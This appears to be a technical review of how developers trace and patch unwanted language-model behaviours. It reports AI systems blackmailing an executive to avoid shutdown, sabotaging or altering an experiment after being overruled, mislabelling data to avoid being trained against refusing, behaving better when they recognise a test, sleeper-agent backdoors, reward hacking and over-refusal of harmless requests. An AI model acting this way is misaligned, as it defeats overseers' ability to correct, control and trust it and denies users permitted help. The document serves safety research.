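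Suppose refusal scores −0.30 in preference pairs about fictional crimes, because it appears mostly in the rejected responses, and +0.02 in the other pairs. The difference is −0.32, so training on this data should make the model refuse less often when a request is presented as fiction. Subtracting the score for the other pairs matters because preferred responses may just be longer, which would make almost every concept appear in them more often.

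The predicted changes accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes after training (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which starts from concepts in the prompt, was less accurate (R² = 0.58) but found rarer behaviours.

The most serious finding was that preference training made models more willing to fulfil harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes one of the pairs responsible, in which the user sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks for help finding a dealer. The preferred response goes along with the request and the rejected one refuses. Other groups of pairs taught the model to invent links on sensitive topics, to praise people who asked nonsensical physics questions, and to recognise which benchmark a question came from. One group consisted of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish. Ai2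 pointed out in its September 2026 account of the work that researchers knew to test for harmful compliance, but nobody would have thought to test for this kind of fan fiction.

### What the fixes cost

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to stop the models from learning to comply with harmful requests. The simplest was to filter out the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response was most clearly a refusal compared with the preferred one.

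Another method, reward shaping, keeps every pair but changes how much the model learns from it. In direct preference optimisation, the loss on a pair is −log σ(m). Here m measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Reward shaping adds a fixed number c for each pair:

L = −log σ(m + c)

The slope of this loss is 1 − σ(m + c) in size, and it determines how strongly the pair pushes on the model. At the start of training m is zero, so an ordinary pair, with c = 0, pushes with a strength of 0.5. c is positive when the pair favours compliance and negative when it favours refusal, so the strength drops to 0.12 at c = 2 and rises to 0.88 at c = −2.

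Each cell in the table gives the rate of harmful responses, followed by the average score on 17 tests of general ability. The 70-billion-parameter model used a different preference dataset.

| Model | Before preference training | Ordinary preference training | With 5% filtered out | With reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7%, 40.4 | 21.7%, 43.4 | 15.6%, 42.9 | 4.0%, 42.5 |
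| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0%, 54.1 | 13.2%, 62.9 | 5.8%, 63.3 | 1.4%, 64.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0%, 58.8 | 14.3%, 69.8 | 5.1%, 68.8 | 3.4%, 68.9 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4%, 50.7 | 19.7%, 62.3 | 5.0%, 62.2 | 0.3%, 63.1 |

Neither fix lowered general ability by more than one point. The larger drawback of reward shaping was over-refusal. Three of the four models went from answering about 98% of harmless requests to answering between 80% and 86%. With filtering, all four still answered at least 93%. For the two smallest models, the researchers tried several settings and reported the best without a held-out test, so those results may be somewhat too favourable.

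Two other methods were less dependable. Steering, which shifts the model's activations along a refusal direction during training, reduced harmful responses to 5.9% on Llama but only to 17.9% on the largest model. A revised version reduced them to 8.8% on the largest model. Inoculation prompting, which involves requesting the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn it as a default, gave no consistent improvement.

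The narrower behaviours hardly moved. Bhalla and colleagues tested fixes for these only on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Behaviour | Before preference training | Ordinary preference training | Best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links, over 100 prompts | 37 | 412 | 354 (filtering) |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 (reward shaping) |
| Features of the fan fiction, average score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 (filtering) |
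| Names the benchmark correctly | 8% | 25% | 23% (reward shaping) |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it required removing 9,732 pairs. The fan fiction probably persisted because the data for supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage, contained many more such stories. The model was also very sycophantic before preference training, and the researchers found few sycophantic pairs in Dolci outside physics. Stronger reward shaping only brought sycophancy back to roughly its level before preference training, and then began to reduce general ability. Corrective examples like those of Wei and colleagues look like the better choice for general sycophancy, since the preference data contained little to remove.

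### What tracing cannot show

A high score means that an example resembles the failure, not that it caused it. To test whether the high-scoring examples caused the failure, a developer has to retrain the model without them and compare it with a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that real training data comes with no record of which examples caused a behaviour, so researchers plant bad examples and see whether their method finds them. Bhalla and colleagues planted mentions of goblins by rewriting about 5% of the training data, and the resulting model mentioned goblins in half of its responses to one set of tests. Their fixes greatly reduced the habit. But the planted examples all share a word, which makes them easier to find than most real causes.

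Filtering can also fail because no particular group of examples is responsible. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing visibly bad responses from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. In Google's Gemini, blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about the date both came largely from the teacher model that supplied the fine-tuning responses. In such cases, changing the teacher may work better than filtering its output, which would fit Xiao and Aranguri's success with dropping whole source models.

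Tracing also cannot find missing examples. If the training data left a situation out, the method will still rank the existing examples, but the highest-ranked ones will mean very little.

Finding and removing the cause depends on access to the training data. Bhalla and colleagues needed the individual preferred and rejected responses, the model from before preference training and the recipe for repeating that training, all of which Ai2 publishes. Influence functions, which estimate how much a single document shaped an answer, also require the documents, as in the work on social reasoning described in Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026). OpenAI could investigate its goblins because it had its own rewards and data. A company that has only the weights of somebody else's model can add corrective examples but can't remove the original cause.

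### Choosing a remedy

These cases support the following order of work:

1. If the failure is already reaching users, add an instruction as a stopgap, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5.
2. Measure the failure in saved versions of the model from before and after each training stage. If it was already common before a stage, look for the cause earlier.
3. If it grew during reinforcement learning, compare the rewards for responses with and without it on the same tasks. Correct any reward that favours it, then check whether later datasets reused the model's responses.
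4. If it grew during training on a fixed dataset, score the examples and read the highest-ranked ones. Remove them or swap their labels, retrain, and compare the result with random removal. If one source supplied many of them, try dropping that source.
5. Write corrective examples if the search finds no cause, if removing the cause fixes only part of the problem, or if the training data is unavailable.

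After steps 3 to 5, measure over-refusal and general ability as well as the failure itself.

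## Does a patch hold in situations it was not trained on?

A corrective dataset can include only a few of the situations in which a failure occurs, so developers rely on the model to apply the correction to the rest. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of patching one serious failure in Anthropic's models and found that the data most similar to the test did not work best.

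### Tests that tempt a model to misbehave

The failure appeared when models worked as agents, using tools such as email without a person approving each step. In one test, the model is an assistant at a fictional company and learns from the company's email that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model could threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancels the shutdown. In two other tests, the model could advance its goals by sabotaging a competing AI's research or by framing someone for a crime. Researchers call these scenarios honeypots because they offer the model an easy chance to misbehave.

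Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* explains that the researchers deliberately left the models no ethical way to reach their goals, and that models generally preferred ethical ways when they had them. The results therefore don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in these tests.

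Kutasov and colleagues considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, training for other skills had produced it, or safety training had left such situations out. They concluded that the last was largely responsible. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so it contained hardly any examples of an agent behaving well. The researchers think the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had tied good conduct to the Claude character.

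### Correct conduct, with and without reasons

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of honeypots much like those in the tests. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misconduct across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

Next, they used a form of self-distillation. The model wrote its responses with temporary instructions in its system prompt, for example to oppose deception and admit uncertainty. Its actions in the new examples were no more correct than before, but it explained its reasons more often. In one response written without the instructions, a model in charge of boat repairs refuses to sabotage a rival system but dwells on the rival's poor safety record. In a response written with them, a model facing a similar temptation points out that changing the performance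 data would falsify records, and plans to object openly to how managers are comparing the two systems. Training on responses written with the best set of instructions reduced misconduct to about 3%.

Reasons might help because fine-tuning acts on every token in a response. A response that only completes the task has few tokens about the temptation, while one that explains the model's choice has many, and a sentence about deception or human oversight is relevant to other dilemmas too. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this hypothesis, nor did they isolate the effect of giving reasons, since their instructions also asked for openness and deference to people. Dataset size was not the cause, because the results were similar when they cut every dataset to exactly 8,000 responses.

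### Advice instead of temptation

The researchers then tried a dataset without honeypots, called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting the defences act immediately only where their actions are easy to reverse.

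| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, correct conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, correct conduct with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the largest honeypot dataset with one twenty-eighth as many tokens. In a broader audit, another model set up many kinds of situation and looked for misconduct. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger honeypot sets.

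Most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers. To write the dataset, Claude drafted users' questions from principles in its constitution, revised the questions, answered them, and then rewrote each answer while consulting the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped the revision of the questions, misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error of the result for the full process. When they skipped the rewriting of the answers, misconduct was 19%, barely better than with no patch, so putting the model in unfamiliar situations was not enough on its own.

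The advice data was also less independent of the tests than its format suggests. Claude chose the principles after reading a summary of the failure, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The test situations were out of distribution, but the developers had written the data with this failure in mind.

### Adding tools that the model never needs

Kutasov and colleagues also tried a much smaller change. They took ordinary safety exercises for reinforcement learning, in which a user makes a harmful request in a chat, and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. They didn't change the user's requests, and the tools were never useful for answering them. When they mixed these exercises with the originals, the model improved slightly but noticeably faster on the honeypot tests.

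A model whose safety training never includes tools can learn to apply that training only when no tools are available. Adding unused tools to the training examples removes that clue, much as Wei and colleagues made the professor's opinion useless as a clue to the right answer. But the researchers who added the tools also changed the system prompts at the same time, so their results don't show how much each change contributed.

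### Documents and stories

A developer can also describe the desired behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Kutasov and colleagues did this with synthetic documents that resembled pretraining text, which they used to train models that had not yet learned to chat. Some of the documents were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution. Others were stories about AI systems that behave well. Many of the stories described difficult conversations, and none of the documents was specifically about blackmail.

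Training on a large dataset of such documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These rates come from the blackmail test alone and from models at an earlier stage of training, so they cannot be compared with the averages in the table. The rate was still falling as the dataset reached about 350 million tokens, more than a hundred times the size of the advice dataset.

To check whether later training would erase these improvements, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, one with only ordinary fine-tuning and three also trained on the documents. They then gave all four reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better than the others throughout this training.

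*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found much less durable effects in open models. In the main experiment, a model chooses a crew for a trading run, either by picking the cheapest or by following an invented charter of seven rules. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about following the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the two approaches later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

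They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed so that the right answer was the cheapest crew instead of the crew selected under the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

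Another experiment with the charter tested how far a correction reaches. The documents covered all seven rules, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model trained on unrelated documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when the researchers replaced documents that showed models following those two rules with general descriptions of the same conduct.

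The two studies differ most on reinforcement learning. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, and the model did not reason before answering, the charter documents raised charter-following by only eight percentage points over the control. One likely reason is that their rewards suited either approach, whereas Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may train on documents differently. On this evidence, it is useful to add documents to examples but risky to replace examples with them. Developers who use documents should also check the fine-tuning data for examples that contradict them.

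### How training can spoil a test

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on honeypots like those in its tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action only twice in about 52,000 prompts from an expanded set of these tests. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model without such training. The honeypot scores had improved more than the model's general conduct, so they were no longer a good measure of it. Optimising a patch against any single benchmark carries the same risk.

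Sonnet 4.5 had also become more likely to notice that it was in a test. When Anthropic gave it 100 honeypots very similar to its training data, it described the situation as a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved.

The researchers tested whether this recognition affected the model's conduct by finding directions in its activations linked to ideas such as testing or fake content, then suppressing them one at a time. Suppressing the most effective directions raised the misconduct rate to between 8% and 9%, though for most directions the rate was between 0% and 5%. Suppressing ten random directions produced no misconduct, so the rise was probably not just caused by disturbing the model. The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without any suppression.

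Only part of the improvement seems to depend on recognising the test. In the research sabotage test, suppressing recognition raised Sonnet 4.5's misconduct rate from zero to only a few per cent, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. In the test about framing someone for financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero.

Anthropic became less confident in these tests. It withheld the full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised the scenarios, according to a system card passage that Willison quotes. It then replaced honeypots in the training of Opus 4.5 with data in which users ask for advice. According to that model's system card, an early version mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 had, but the rate rose to a similar level during training. Suppressing the finished model's recognition of tests increased its blackmail only slightly. Anthropic nevertheless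 stopped treating the honeypots as its main evidence on this kind of failure.

Anthropic found in its 2026 assessment that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, but this had so far made only a modest difference to its behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider it sensible to train directly on the failing situation when the problem is narrow, such as one specific jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). If a particular trick works on a model, examples of that trick are exactly what the developer needs to fix, but the blackmail scenarios were a small sample of a much broader failure.

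### Sleeper Agents: behaviour that survives safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed a more extreme version of this problem. They trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to misbehave. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that this hidden behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, preference training and adversarial training, in which developers provoke a failure and train the model not to repeat it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they appeared safe in tests while the hidden behaviour remained.

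Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary training creates it. Later research has found milder differences between behaviour in tests and in ordinary use that nobody planted, including models behaving better when they recognise a test. Other work has also found bad behaviour hard to detect. Baines and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a model trained to seek rewards took destructive actions to get them, yet looked the same as an ordinary model in chat tests. Researchers now also search models' internal activations for signs of deception. Anthropic found none in Sonnet 4.5, but described the search as far from conclusive.

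### How to test a patch

To measure what a patch has done, a developer needs a control model trained the same way but without the corrective examples. Ideally, the developer replaces those examples with the same amount of other text, as Baines and colleagues did. Their control followed the five demonstrated rules just as reliably as the model trained on documents about the charter. Without the control, they might have credited the documents with an improvement that came entirely from the fine-tuning examples. Anthropic's relationship-guidance patch lacked such a comparison.

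The tests should also come from a different source from the training data. If the same model, using the same instructions, writes both the corrective examples and the tests, the two may share patterns that users' conversations lack. It helps to hold out whole types of situation instead of random examples, as Baines and colleagues did with two of the rules. Outside testers are useful too. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave versions of it to the UK AI Security Institute and to Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception.

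*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) shows that new scenarios can reveal problems an existing test misses. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the original blackmail test. The researchers invented new situations and ran each one 20 times per model. In one, a research agent objects to an experiment and is overruled. No Claude model secretly sabotaged the experiment, but Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered it without permission in 13 of the 20 runs, telling the team each time.

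Another set of tests asked Claude models to label transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, where the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when told that the correct one would be used to train future models not to refuse, and 16.7% of the time when told it would have the opposite consequence. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted some scenarios to the models being tested, so these rates are not estimates of ordinary behaviour or a fair ranking of models. But the tests do show that fixing blackmail had not stopped Claude models from acting on their own judgement against instructions.

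Finally, a patch needs testing on realistic traffic. Developers can have the patched model continue real conversations in which earlier models failed, as Anthropic did for personal guidance, or they can monitor a limited release. While Anthropic's staff used early versions of Sonnet 4.5 for programming, another model checked about 10% of Sonnet's actions. It occasionally found risky ones, such as code with weaker security settings than intended, but no attempts to hide them. Developers need evidence from both ordinary work and elaborate honeypots, because ordinary work is less likely to look like a test but rarely gives a model a strong incentive to misbehave.

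### Measuring coverage

To measure a patch's coverage, a developer lists the situations in which the failure can occur, runs the patched and control models in each, and counts those in which the failure rate drops below a chosen level. The measured coverage depends on that level. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, GLM-4.5-Air followed five of seven rules reliably and the other two about half the time. A strict standard gives coverage of five out of seven, or 71%, while counting any improvement over the control could give a higher figure.

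Counting corrected situations also treats common and rare ones alike. Suppose a patch completely corrects 14 of 20 situations, but the other six cause 60% of the failures that users encounter. Coverage is 70%, but the patch prevents only 40% of those failures. Developers can use interaction logs to weight each situation by its share of failures, provided they have some way of finding failures that users don't report.

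Spreading tests over many situations also leaves fewer for each one, so it is important to know how much a given number of successful tests can rule out.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose that a patched model fails each test with probability p, and that the results are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A cautious developer wants to know the highest failure rate that could plausibly produce a clean result. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

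(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p. The equation becomes −np ≈ −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all 3,000 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. With any higher rate, the developer would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The perfect test result is therefore consistent with as many as 1,000 failures in a million conversations.

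| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, so the true rate could be much lower, or even zero. With one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. The approximation is slightly too high for very small samples. Twenty clean runs, as in Lynch and colleagues' experiments, give an exact limit of 14%.

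If a developer spreads 3,000 tests evenly over 20 situations, each gets 150 tests. If the patch passes them all, the upper limit on its overall failure rate is still 0.1%, as long as users encounter the situations equally often, but the limit for any one situation is 2%. A patch that failed in 1% of conversations in one situation would have a 22% chance of passing all 150 tests for it.

The bound holds only if the tests resemble the conversations that users will have. Sonnet 4.5 failed none of 100 honeypots, which would put its failure rate at no more than 3%, but the rate reached 8% or 9% when researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests. Suppression is artificial, so the higher rate does not estimate failures in real use either, but it shows that a bound calculated from tests the model recognises may not apply elsewhere.

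Tests can also repeat the same few scenarios. With extended thinking switched on, Sonnet 4.5 took no deceptive actions in about 26,000 prompts, which nominally limits the rate of such actions to 0.012%. But the passage that Willison quotes describes the test suite as many similar variants of three core scenarios. The result can therefore be good evidence about how the model behaves in those three scenarios, but it is very weak evidence about any others.

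The developer must also recognise failures when they occur. If an automatic grader catches only 80% of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 apparently clean tests rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. The correction would be larger for failures that are hard to detect, such as subtle false claims.

A model could misbehave too rarely for testing to catch. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 gives the example of a model that inserts a security flaw in one of every million pieces of code it writes. To see whether models could deliberately act this rarely, Anthropic told them to output a particular word at least once in a simulated deployment, but rarely enough that it would not appear in a 10% sample. None succeeded in deployments of more than 1,000 requests. This is reassuring about deliberate evasion, but accidental failures can also be too rare for testing to catch.

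### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

Confirming a low failure rate takes many tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ordinary testing misses by giving five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its most predictable response to each. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, the model gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them.

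They then developed a cheaper way to estimate such rare failures, using a method called importance sampling. They shift the model's activations to create an unsafe version that fails much more often. They draw responses from this version and correct for having made failures more likely. The estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/k) × sum of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The sum runs over all k responses. For each response x, p(x) is its probability under the model being tested, q(x) is its probability under the unsafe version, and h(x) is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

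Suppose that 50 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and that the real model is a thousandth as likely as the unsafe version to write each of them. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. If the developer had drawn 500 responses from the real model instead, they would have had about a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, though they tested each on only 20 questions designed to provoke it.

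They also found that a low failure rate for one wording of a request is a poor guide to the rate for others. They had another model rewrite the requests in 25 ways without trying to get around the safety training. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the most dangerous rewording. A developer could test the original wording thousands of times, see almost no harmful answers, and still miss a common failure with another wording.

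Estimates for many requests can help to predict the worst case among new ones. If F is the share of tested requests whose failure probability is no higher than some limit, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is

1 − Fⁿ

If 99.9% of tested requests are below the limit, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests exceeds it. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to make such predictions about the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they divided the requests at random, so rewordings of the same question could appear in both groups. The result therefore supports such predictions only for requests similar to those already tested.

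The method needs access to the model's weights, which a patch's developer normally has. It also depends on the grader and on an unsafe version of the model that fails in the same ways as the real one. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering. They describe how to extend it to longer conversations, but a developer would first need a realistic simulation of what users write next.

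## What else changes when one behaviour is patched?

A patch can correct its target and still change something that nobody meant to change, as when the PALMS answers gave GPT-3 new biases about religious groups. This happens because all behaviours share the same weights. Let g be the slope of the loss on a corrective example and h the slope of the loss on an unrelated example, each with one number per weight. A training step moves the weights by −η × g, where η is the step size. If the step is small, the loss on the unrelated example changes by about

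−η × (g · h)

Here g · h is the sum of the products of the matching entries of g and h. Suppose the model has two weights, with g = (2, −1), h = (−1, 1) and η = 0.1. Then g · h is −3, so the unrelated loss rises by 0.3. If g · h were positive, the unrelated behaviour would improve. Ordinary fine-tuning never calculates h, so it doesn't protect behaviour that the dataset leaves out.

### Over-refusal

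Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how the amount of safety data affects both harmful answers and needless refusals. They added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions to 20,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model, on each mixture. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote safe responses, mostly refusals, to the harmful instructions.

Without safety examples in its training data, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. With 2,000, however, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the dataset had too few such prompts. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the overcaution;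 the model's score on a reading test, for example, was 77.2 with no safety examples and 77.1 with 2,000.

The wording of the refusals also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated each safety response into a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason for it. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the text of the safety responses. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

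| Safety responses in the training data | Harmless lookalikes answered | Harmful requests answered, on two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason, then refusal | 60% | 2% and 4% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 3% and 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 4% and 5% |

When every safety example opens with the same apology, a model can lower its loss by apologising whenever a prompt contains a phrase such as "blow up". It then refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon. If an example instead opens by explaining why counterfeiting money is illegal, the model has to use more of the prompt to predict the response. Leaving out the apology slightly increased compliance with harmful requests, from 2% to 6% on one test.

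Another remedy is to add harmless examples matched to the cues that models associate with refusing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models are more likely to refuse harmless requests whose meaning is close to these cues, and that adding matched examples substantially reduced over-refusal while preserving strong defences against jailbreaks. Checking that the safety data is labelled correctly is not enough, because models trained on correct labels may still refuse harmless requests (*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, 2026).

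### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken a model's earlier safety training if the dataset contains no safety examples, because every example shows the model complying. Researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting.

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) asked which safety examples best limit this damage. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a few examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data. A classifier sorted the safety data by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. When the researchers added 50 examples of a single kind, refusals of harmful requests worked best. Their behaviour-aware sampling method therefore picks only these refusals and draws them evenly from categories of harm such as theft and violence.

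The table gives harm scores from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Behaviour-aware sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Selecting examples carefully helped most with around 150 examples and made little difference with 1,000. A developer could get a score below 1.19 by adding 250 random examples, but over-refusal rose with the number of examples, so using as few as possible is better.

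These scores compare fine-tuned models with one another, not with Llama 2 before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much safety the model had lost. The method also worked on models that already had safety training. With 50 examples, it lowered Llama 3 Instruct's harm score from 1.28 to 1.14.

Many of the refusals that Pham and colleagues found most effective open with the kind of apology that Kim and Kim blame for over-refusal. The two results are compatible, because training on blunt refusals can teach a model to refuse harmful requests while also leading it to refuse harmless ones that look similar. A developer could choose examples with behaviour-aware sampling and then rewrite the responses to give only specific reasons, though neither team tested this combination.

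### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also produce misbehaviour with no obvious connection to the training data. Nadaf (2026) recounts the original experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. They gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen before the experiment.

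The control conditions suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not cause the broader misconduct, and neither did training on nearly the same insecure code when the user had asked for the flaws for educational purposes. One explanation is that a model trained to hide flaws from an unsuspecting user learns to write as a malicious character would, and that this affects its answers on every subject.

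Later experiments support part of this account. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on either good or subtly harmful answers in four subjects. After training on harmful legal, medical or security advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 20% to 26% of general questions. After training on good answers in those subjects, the rate was at most 0.33%. The difference was smaller for code, where the rate was 4.0% after training on harmful answers and 1.3% after training on good ones.

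The evidence about intent is less consistent. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and training on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first training step, using a measure similar to g · h. Insecure code pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers than educational code did, but the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared.

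Harmless data can have a similar effect. *Position* (2026) describes models that gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Rates this low are hard to interpret. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that they depend on the judge and the scoring thresholds, and that misalignment can be hard to distinguish from a general loss of ability.

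Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that changing only the format of the training data, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They could also predict which prompts would be most affected by measuring each prompt's distance from the centre of the training data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts (the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73). A developer could use the same measurement to decide which prompts to test first, although it has been demonstrated only for harmful training data.

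Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model adopts an evil character, because telling a model to play one does not produce that pattern of distance. Nadaf's results support the idea. He identified a part of the original model's activations that differs between reckless and cautious characters, and removed it throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so a developer who used this method on a patch might also block the patch.

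Developers rarely put harmful answers in corrective datasets on purpose, but they can include them by accident. For example, a developer might try to make a model more concise by training it on short, confident answers to medical questions. If many of those answers were subtly wrong, the dataset would resemble the one that Kaczér and colleagues used to cause misalignment. Reviewers should therefore check the whole response, not only the feature that the patch is meant to change.

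### When consistency makes a fault worse

Consistency training teaches a model to give matching responses across versions of a prompt or across samples. The model's own responses serve as the targets, so the training needs no labelled answers, but it can also reinforce faults the model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani deliberately introduced faults into seven open models and then applied seven consistency methods. The faults included sycophancy, emergent misalignment and reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored).

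The five methods in which the model generates its own training examples reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%, but sycophancy in only 25%. Training a model to give the same response to a prompt with a misleading cue as it gives without the cue lowered reward hacking by an average of 48.5 percentage points and raised sycophancy by 10.0.

The likely reason is that sycophantic responses follow a fixed pattern of validation and praise, which grows stronger when a model is trained to agree with itself. Reward hacking takes many forms and is easier to disrupt. Africa and Mani also found that selecting among responses contributed to the problem. When models trained on their single most predictable response to each prompt, with no selection, sycophancy hardly changed.

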